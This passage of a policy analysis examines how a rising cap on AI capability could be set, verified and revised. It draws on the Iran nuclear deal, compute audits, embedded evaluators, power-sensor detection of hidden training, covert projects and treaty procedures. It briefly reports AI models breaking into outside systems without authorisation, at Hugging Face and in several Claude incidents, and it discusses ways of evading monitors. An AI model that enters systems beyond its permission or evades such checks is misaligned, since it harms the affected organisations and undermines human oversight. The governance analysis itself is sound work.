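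Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit and then the enrichment cap. It abandoned the limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and announced in January 2020 that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers. These steps came about two months apart, and Iran offered to reverse them if it got the promised benefits. In 2021, it stopped allowing the additional inspections and began enriching to 60%. In July 2022, the head of the IAEA described the programme as "galloping ahead" with "very limited visibility", according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*.

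Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The following month, Iran passed a law under which it suspended cooperation with the IAEA (Xinhua, *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader*, 2026). Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in late September.

A wider war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. A ceasefire followed in April, and a memorandum in June set a deadline of 17 August for a new nuclear agreement. The two sides missed that deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). In November, Iran repeated that it would not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with the United States (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave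 Country*). Even with an agreement, inspectors would have to account for material they have not been able to monitor properly for years. Former officials expect that to be a "heavy slog" (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*).

### How the sanctions returned automatically

UN sanctions normally need a vote of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. The negotiators prevented this by making the old sanctions return by default. A party that believed Iran was seriously violating the agreement could complain to a joint commission. If about 35 days of talks left that party dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council, which would then vote on whether to continue lifting the sanctions. The sanctions would return unless the Council adopted such a resolution within 30 days, so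 a permanent member's veto would bring them back rather than block them.

The procedure for restoring sanctions worked as designed in 2025. The three European governments notified the Security Council on 28 August, only four members voted to keep the sanctions off, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China disputed that this was legal. The Europeans had to act before 18 October, when their power to bring back the sanctions would have expired.

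The penalty did not keep Iran within the limits, however. The Europeans began the complaints procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five years before going to the Security Council. Iran had warned in the agreement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using the penalty risked ending whatever cooperation remained. The agreement had no lighter penalty for smaller breaches.

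The mechanism also applied only to Iran. When the United States left, Iran had no equivalent penalty to impose and could respond only by reducing its compliance. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the return of sanctions, but most of the Council's members said it had given up that right by leaving.

### Expiry dates and political withdrawal

The agreement collapsed before its main limits were due to loosen. The United States left 28 months after the agreement took effect and more than five years before the first scheduled increase in centrifuge production. Nobody knows whether Iran would have expanded gradually from 2024, or whether the other countries would have accepted that expansion.

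The withdrawal led to the short breakout time that critics had feared, and much earlier than they had expected. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated that Iran's breakout time was one or two weeks, which was shorter than the Bipartisan Policy Center had predicted for about 2032 under the agreement. Critics could reply that Iran could move so quickly because the agreement had let it keep its enrichment plants and store many of its centrifuges. A stricter agreement, if Iran had accepted it, might have left more time after a collapse.

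The expiry dates contributed to the withdrawal, since Trump used them to argue that the agreement was inadequate. A schedule can therefore lose support years before any limit changes. But Trump had other objections, and the agreement was politically vulnerable from the start. In April 2015, before negotiators had finished the text, Scott Walker, a possible presidential candidate, promised to withdraw on his first day in office, even if American allies wanted to stay. Congress had not ratified the agreement as a treaty, which made it easier for a new president to leave, and permanent limits would not have changed that.

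Some UN restrictions that accompanied the agreement are more direct evidence of how limits with fixed end dates work. The arms embargo expired in October 2020 and the missile restrictions in October 2023, both on schedule, although Iran had been breaching the nuclear limits since July 2019. Neither expiry required anyone to show that Iran had complied with the agreement. The Iran Primer quotes an arms control expert who expected the second expiry to have little immediate effect, because Iran had long ignored the missile restrictions.

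### What an AI agreement could copy

Governments could derive an AI ceiling from a target delay, as the negotiators did with breakout time. They would decide how much warning they needed before a developer could reach a dangerous capability, and set the limit far enough below that capability to provide it. Their estimate of the delay would be much less reliable than the one for uranium, because the work needed to reach a given AI capability is understood far less well than the work needed to enrich uranium. The deal's limits on advanced centrifuges are also relevant, because better algorithms weaken a compute cap much as better centrifuges would have weakened a cap on the number of centrifuges.

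An AI agreement could also stagger its dates. Auditors could keep their access for years after a ceiling rose or lapsed, and developers could test a more capable model under supervision before they were allowed to use it widely. Drafters should publish the whole schedule. They could also replace the Iran agreement's "whichever is earlier" with "whichever is later", so that a date alone could not raise the ceiling. In the Iran deal, that wording would have prevented restrictions from expiring while Iran was in breach.

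The reversed vote would be useful wherever one powerful country could block a penalty. For example, the parties could agree to stop supplying AI chips to a violator unless they voted within 30 days to continue. An AI agreement would also need smaller penalties for minor breaches, which governments would be more willing to use. The penalties would have to last as long as the limits they enforced and apply to every party, including the one with the most advanced AI.

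## How could anyone check that a developer is under the ceiling?

Inspectors enforcing an AI ceiling would have to estimate how capable a model is, or how much of a company's computing power went into improving it. They could not measure either directly, whereas inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium.

A complete halt to frontier training would be easier to check than a ceiling, because any large training run would violate the halt. Under a ceiling, developers may keep training, and a permitted run looks much like a forbidden one from outside, so inspectors have to measure how capable the model is. They can keep refining the same tests if the ceiling is fixed, but they need harder tests each time it rises, and each new round of measurement could give a wrong answer. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a compliant developer over the limit, the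 chance of at least one such error over ten steps is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

### What inspectors would need to see

Published documents would not be enough to show that a developer is under the ceiling. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 model developers had made about their systems, and could directly verify only 21% from the information released alongside them.

Checking a limit on compute requires records of what a company's chips were doing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute, the location of chips, and the origin of training data among the things that inspectors could verify when it was published or in the near future.

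Checking a limit on a capability score requires access to models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. This is a serious problem for a ceiling, because passing a test shows only that a model is at least that capable.

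For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. A regulator that enforced a ceiling this way would depend on the developer for most of its evidence.

Testing only the finished model may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing problem applies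 to any ceiling that covers internal use.

Checking a limit on pretraining loss requires a secret test text. The regulator would not want to give the text to the company, and the company would not want to give its model to the regulator. They would need a computer they both trust to run the model on the text and report only the score.

Lifland thinks almost every limit also needs compute accounting, even limits on something other than compute. During a waiting period, for example, auditors must confirm that the company is not using the restricted model internally. To do this, they have to verify that the compute they can see is doing what the company declared, and that the company has no hidden compute on which it could break the rule.

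### A compute audit, step by step

Under Larsen and Dean's audit scheme, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a company first logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a job that runs a finished model, it records which model and whether the results feed back into training. The company keeps transcripts too, except where it has promised a customer not to retain data.

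AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for instance in spares or newly installed machines not yet in use.

An hour on a new chip can do several times as much work as an hour on an old one, so the company converts all chip-hours to a common unit. Suppose it uses 1,000 hours of Nvidia's B200 for research and 2,000 hours of the H200 for customers. If every hour counts equally, research takes 33% of the compute. If hours are weighted by the processing performance that export controls measure (about 36,000 for the B200 and 15,800 for the H200), research takes 53%. Those weights would not suit every job, because some depend more on memory speed. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can see how much the choice of ratios affects the result.

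The company publishes the audited result, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure includes the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Even a sample that small could be informative. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities research, and each choice was independent, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If the true figure were 2%, a single sample would include one only 45% of the time, but 26 samples a year would almost certainly include at least one. Reviewers would still have to recognise that the project was misclassified.

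Larsen and Dean want misreporting to carry a penalty. They suggest that companies put the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, or employees might mislead them.

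### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would put companies under strong pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is their own estimate, not a measurement from real audits.

How much the error matters depends on what it is 6% of. The disclosures give shares of a company's total compute, so the more natural reading is six percentage points of that total. A company that reported 15% could then be using up to 21%. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, the company could be using at most 15.9%.

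The difference is large when converted into time. The formula for research speed that Tadepalli uses, applied to the estimate that a 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, gives:

| Meaning of the 6% error | Highest true share under a 15% cap | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Six percentage points of total compute | 21% | 7.5 to 8.5 months |
| 6% of the reported share | 15.9% | About 11 months |

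The shorter delay in the first row assumes that the work of AI agents rises and falls with research compute, and the longer one assumes that research labour stays the same. Under either assumption, an error of six points could shorten the delay by about a third.

A regulator could compensate by setting the reported limit below the intended one. To keep true use below 15%, the reported limit would have to be 9% on the first reading and about 14.2% on the second. A 9% limit would deprive honest companies of two fifths of the research compute that the law was meant to allow them.

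The error also limits how small each increase in the ceiling can be. If the ceiling rose from 15% to 20%, an error of six points would be larger than the increase, and a company reporting 15% might already be using more than the next level would permit. Drafters would need to set larger increases or require more accurate audits.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He said they would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

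A team from METR had begun this work by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Other companies may follow, because the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

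METR's six-person team has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require them to redact sensitive information.

METR's reports of 5 November are an example of this. The assessment behind them started before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that there were redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

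A similar arrangement could work for a ceiling, since an evaluator can report that a model is over the limit without revealing how the company built it. But outsiders would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and rival companies would want the same evaluator or at least the same tests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

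Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot provide a real check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside if they applied to it.

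He wrote this in September. METR has since said publicly that Anthropic's July models may have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, so its closeness to Anthropic has not stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. His objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot send its regulator away, whereas Anthropic accepted its evaluators voluntarily. A binding ceiling would need evaluators the company could not dismiss, and a law could require that without changing their daily work much.

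### Checking another country

A government can order companies on its own territory to admit auditors, but it needs the local government's consent to send them abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that whether an international agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well states can verify each other's compliance. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), the writer josefely divides verification methods into unilateral ones, such as satellite surveillance, and bilateral ones, which need the other side's cooperation.

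The parties first have to agree on what they are checking, whatever method they use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, somebody could check the claim that "these 20,000 chips did no training in March", but not that "we are developing AI responsibly". The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

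Counting chips comes first, because inspectors cannot check the use of chips they don't know about. Few companies have the computing power to develop frontier models, which helps. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as the H200 (an invented figure), 300,000 would be untracked. Working together at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. But many of them would be scattered among small owners, and somebody would have to collect them in secret. Each chip draws about 700 watts, so all 300,000 would need more than 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A tenth as many would be easier to hide but would take more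 than three months to complete the same run.

### Inspectors or instruments?

People disagree about whether states could start checking now. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would be enough. Inspectors could work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment, as they do in nuclear power and banking. This would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

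David (in Somerville) (2026), who describes himself as a non-expert, is less optimistic. After reviewing the technical literature in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, he thinks the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on.

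The two views overlap, since both rely on inspectors at first. But a rising ceiling needs more checking than a shutdown does, because data centres stay open and developers keep training models close to the limit. An inspector might notice a huge unapproved training run but be unable to tell whether an approved one had gone 20% over its allowance.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, describes instruments that could help with this and require little trust between the two sides. Devices called network taps observe the data passing between servers in a data centre. The system then repeats some of the declared computations in a separate, jointly monitored environment and compares the results. That environment releases only a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on. It could probably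 also hold the secret text for a limit on loss.

The design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring to stop either side from cheating. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the repeated computation. They would let a developer prove that a training run followed its declared plan without revealing anything else about the run. Researchers have not yet made them practical for frontier training runs.

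Other instruments need no access to a company's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply to measure the electric current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip used for AI. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of the chip idling, training models and running finished ones (inference). Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

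The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson used it as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false alarm rate would be far too high for a large data centre if inspectors treated every chip separately. With 100,000 chips, they would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at the same time. The method also depends on the initial recording of permitted work. When the recording was incomplete, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. But a corrupted recording could make the monitor miss training without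 warning, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording process.

Even a perfect version would only distinguish training from other work. That could help enforce a ban on training at a particular site, but to enforce a ceiling that permits training, inspectors would also need to know how much training took place and what model it produced.

### Covert projects

Domestic audits and checks on declared workloads would not find a covert project, one that a government or company hides from inspectors altogether. Other countries would have to rely on chip records, satellites, and intelligence from people or intercepted communications. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, includes monitoring by intelligence agencies among the capabilities that still need development.

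Hiding chips becomes more useful as algorithms improve, because the same chips can then train more capable models. A hidden stock that was harmless when a treaty began could become dangerous within a few years, while the official ceiling was still rising slowly.

The AI Futures Project argues that Plan A's public research would let countries understand what others are doing and enforce safeguards. But a covert project could read that research too. Partly for this reason, Plan A raises capability mainly by adding chips rather than improving algorithms, because a covert project can copy a published method much more easily than it can obtain more chips.

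The plan also assumes that untrackable computing power won't become feasible for about ten years. A ceiling that lasted longer would need another way to find covert projects. In the scenario, better lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but an agreement designed today can't rely on those tools.

Better instruments would not solve the problem of inspecting military sites. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A leaves open who would inspect infrastructure linked to the armed forces and who would set the capability thresholds. If countries exempt their military data centres, the ceiling covers only civilian developers, but including those centres would require each country to admit a rival to some of its most sensitive facilities.

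### What exists now

Some of this technology is beyond the design stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes pilots and testbeds running in 2026, although Amodo builds such hardware and so has a commercial interest in it. IFP still wants more testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could try the tools together.

| Method | What it could check | State in December 2026 |
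|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Models and records inside one company | At work in Anthropic since October |
| Capability tests before release | Whether a model is at least this capable | In use, but with too few hard tasks to bound the best models |
| Shared text for loss | Loss across companies | Feasible, but companies still use their own texts |
| Compute disclosures | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Detailed proposal from November |
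| Inspectors and satellites | Shutdowns and very large sites | Available, but inspectors need consent |
| Sensors on the power supply | Training hidden among permitted work | Successful experiment |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether declared work matches actual work | Not ready to deploy |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Training history, without revealing secrets | Not yet practical for frontier training |

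The summary of Plan A estimates that the plan's verification technology would take one to two years to develop. If work began in January 2027, the tools would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. A ceiling that took effect that same month and rose every six months would have risen two to four times by then, so checks on its first steps would have to rely on inspectors and developers' own records.

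## Who should move the ceiling, and by what procedure?

A ceiling that rose in five-point steps on the ECI would have to move about every three and a half months to keep up with the leading models at their recent rate of progress. Few governments revise a rule that often. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because both act so slowly.

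The power to move the limit could lie with an automatic formula, a regulator, a vote of treaty parties, or the developers themselves. Each does well on some tests and badly on others:

| Who moves the limit | Speed | Resistance to lobbying | Response to surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Immediate | High once the law is in force, unless companies can influence the inputs | Only to events the drafters foresaw |
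| Regulator | Days to months | Depends on its independence and on who can overrule it | Good, if it has the evidence and the power to act |
| Treaty vote | About a year under the Montreal Protocol's procedure | Fairly high, because companies must persuade many governments | Slow |
| Developers | The same day | Lowest, because the interested parties decide | Fast, but they can loosen limits as easily as tighten them |

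### When a promise isn't credible

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government that is free to change its plans may do worse than one that is bound by them. The plan that is best today may no longer be best once people have acted on it. People foresee this, so they don't believe the plan. For example, a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain may announce that it won't pay for flood defences there. But people expect it to protect them once enough of them live there, so they build anyway.

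Their main example is inflation:

unemployment = normal rate − λ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here λ is how strongly unemployment responds to unexpected inflation. Suppose the normal unemployment rate is 5%, λ is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. A government that creates 4% inflation cuts unemployment to 4%. But people soon learn to expect 4% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays high. The government would have done better under a rule it could not break.

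A ceiling on AI has the same problem as the flood plain. Suppose a government promises to hold the limit at 180 until 2029, and holding it would avoid harm worth 10 units (all these figures are invented). If companies believe the promise, they plan for it, and holding the limit costs the economy 4 units. If they doubt it, they build data centres and hire researchers for the next level, and holding the limit then costs 12. Because 12 is more than 10, the government raises the limit early, as the companies expected.

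A law that nobody could change would remove the companies' doubts and produce a net gain of 6. But suppose there is a one in five chance that safety research makes the next level nearly harmless, so that holding the limit avoids only 1 unit of harm. The law would then produce a net loss of 3. Its average gain falls to 4.2, compared with 4.8 for an ideal government that everyone trusted to lift the limit only in that case. In this example, a rigid law is still better than a promise nobody believes as long as the chance of such a safety advance is below two in three.

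The more serious problem for a rising ceiling is that a rigid schedule raises the limit even if the next level proves more dangerous than anyone expected. Drafters can reduce that risk with a quick procedure for holding or lowering the limit and a slow one for raising it ahead of schedule. Companies would then have little reason to bet on an early increase, and officials could still react to a new danger.

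### Leaving it to a formula

Setting the ceiling by formula comes closest to the rule that Kydland and Prescott recommended. Companies would lobby mainly while the law was being drafted, because they would have nobody to persuade afterwards. They could still influence the formula's inputs, for example by publishing a model that raises the index.

A formula cannot respond to events its drafters left out. If a model broke into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July, a limit tied to a benchmark score would still rise on the next scheduled date. The law could cancel an increase after any specified type of incident, but that would give companies a reason to hide incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation,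 and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents too. These companies might have disclosed less if each report had frozen the ceiling for everyone. Such a clause would be more workable if embedded evaluators had a duty to report incidents.

### A regulator with discretion

Amodei's November outline would give a government agency broad discretion, including the power to lengthen waiting periods and block training runs. Parekh considers the power to block training the most far-reaching idea in the essay and describes it as close to requiring a licence to train, since the agency would not need to show an imminent risk.

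Control over the length of the waiting period alone would matter, and companies would have good reason to argue over every week of it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In their estimates, each extra day of waiting between 14 and 60 days adds about two days of delay.

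The AI industry has already won an argument over how long the government can review models. A draft executive order of May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, and that the order he eventually signed allows 30 days. An agency whose head the president can dismiss would face the same pressure each time it considered raising the ceiling.

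Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, shows how little power a regulator might have. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, and no other agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc reports that the risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

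Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the bill did not mention the harm of failing to block it. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Because the bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. A ceiling under such a law would change only as fast as Congress acted, and Congress left the export-control measure MTOPS in force for years after officials had stopped believing in it.

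Supporters of the draft could answer that a court protects companies from a government that abuses its power. Hashim, who credits the bill with good provisions on security and automated AI research, attributes its caution to Anthropic's own experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch". The concern is reasonable, because an official who can hold back one company's model can favour its competitors. But a court that had to be convinced of an imminent disaster would be little use for pacing, which is meant to slow companies well before that point.

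Six weeks later, Amodei's position had changed considerably from the draft. He now wants the agency to follow an administrative process that, according to Parekh, would prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. A court could then check whether the agency had followed the process, and would not have to decide for itself how dangerous the model was.

Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states can be stricter in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers. The federal government and the states would then share the power to move a ceiling. If the federal government raised its limit to 185 and California kept its own at 180, companies that develop their models in California would have to stay at 180 or move the work elsewhere.

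Congress may not create such an agency soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### A vote of treaty parties

The best precedent for revising limits by international vote is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But the parties can change the schedule for a chemical already on the list by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it.

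The parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet to decide on it. They try to agree by consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new schedule normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments of it.

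The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, always by consensus. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. In 2007, they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, by ten years for developing countries. Amendments have taken much longer. The parties agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

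The possibility of a vote probably helped the parties reach consensus, since a country that held out knew it could be outvoted and still bound. Expert panels also reported regularly to the parties on the science and on available substitutes, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Chemical companies that had developed substitutes stood to gain from an earlier deadline.

AI companies have no comparable reason to want a lower ceiling, so tightening an AI treaty could meet more resistance. A two-part majority would also work differently for AI. It might require the support of most countries with frontier developers and most countries without them. If only the United States and China had frontier developers, a majority of that group would mean both, so either could block any change. That would still be safer than the naval escalator clause, under which one country's decision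 could raise the limits for all.

The procedure is also slow, because six months' notice and a six-month wait before a change takes effect add up to a year. Governments could use the vote to set a schedule for several years and let a smaller technical body postpone individual increases. A country that objected to a postponement could appeal to the full meeting, with the limit unchanged in the meantime.

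### Developers and their own thresholds

Companies can act faster than any government. Anthropic introduced its 14-day waiting period and put off training its next model without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and will delay training beyond January if its progress on safety falls short. But Parekh reports that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

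A longer-term commitment can change, as Anthropic's did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 resembled a milestone rule, because the company promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and relied more on published safety goals and risk reports. Another version followed in July 2026.

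Some of these changes may have been sensible. A company that wrote its thresholds in 2023 could not have known which tests would work three years later, and Anthropic argued that it would achieve little by stopping if less careful competitors carried on. But this is the situation Kydland and Prescott described, because the promise was easy to make while the limit was far away and became hard to keep as the models approached it.

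OpenAI's policy of April 2025 explicitly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI tightened its rules in autumn 2026, after pausing its most advanced training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

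These reviews could act as safety gates, but OpenAI decides whether its own models pass. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal review helps only if someone can enforce its result against the executives.

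The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses part of this problem. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements and sets no limit on capability. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Mascellino notes that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

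Agreeing on a common ceiling at those meetings would be risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products looks like such an agreement. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled. Arguing that an agreement protects safety is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take that argument to Congress.

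Companies can still act separately, share safety methods, or ask for a law together. Congress could exempt an agreement on AI from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already offers a defence to companies that follow certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. Scientific American reports that Anthropic planned to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Government participation helps politically, but it makes an agreement between competitors legal only if the government uses a power to authorize it.

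### Should the leading company set the pace?

The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not have this much influence. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without government backing. He argues that if they earn much less than the company's engineers, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

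Amodei, however, asks for binding law, and Anthropic could not withdraw from a law as it can from its own policy. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the safety law.

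This answers the complaint about revisable promises better than the one about self-interest. Ten weeks before the November essay, Karpf wrote that Amodei consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that favoured Anthropic. The October draft bill supports Karpf's claim, since it would have made Anthropic's models hard to block. The November outline is better evidence for Amodei, because it would let an agency stop Anthropic's training runs.

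Whether a limit favours the leader depends on its design. With a ceiling of 180, a company at 179 has almost no room to advance, while a competitor at 170 can catch up. Imposing the same waiting period on everyone slows both companies and may preserve the leader's advantage. A lawmaker who shared Karpf's suspicion could therefore accept Amodei's case for pacing and still choose a ceiling over a waiting period.

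Amodei also admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over safety practices but speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as into better safety practices, and could encourage those practices from second place. If Mowshowitz is right, leading the field gives Anthropic little claim to decide when the ceiling should rise. It would still have to supply much of the evidence, since it knows its own models best.

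### Rise unless someone objects, or stay unless someone approves?

When officials are late, divided or short of staff, the default determines whether the ceiling rises. The limit on models used for research rises when Amodei's waiting period ends, unless the agency extends the period. OpenAI's proposal would raise the limits only as safeguards are proven, so the limits would stay where they are until someone approves an increase, although the company has not said who.

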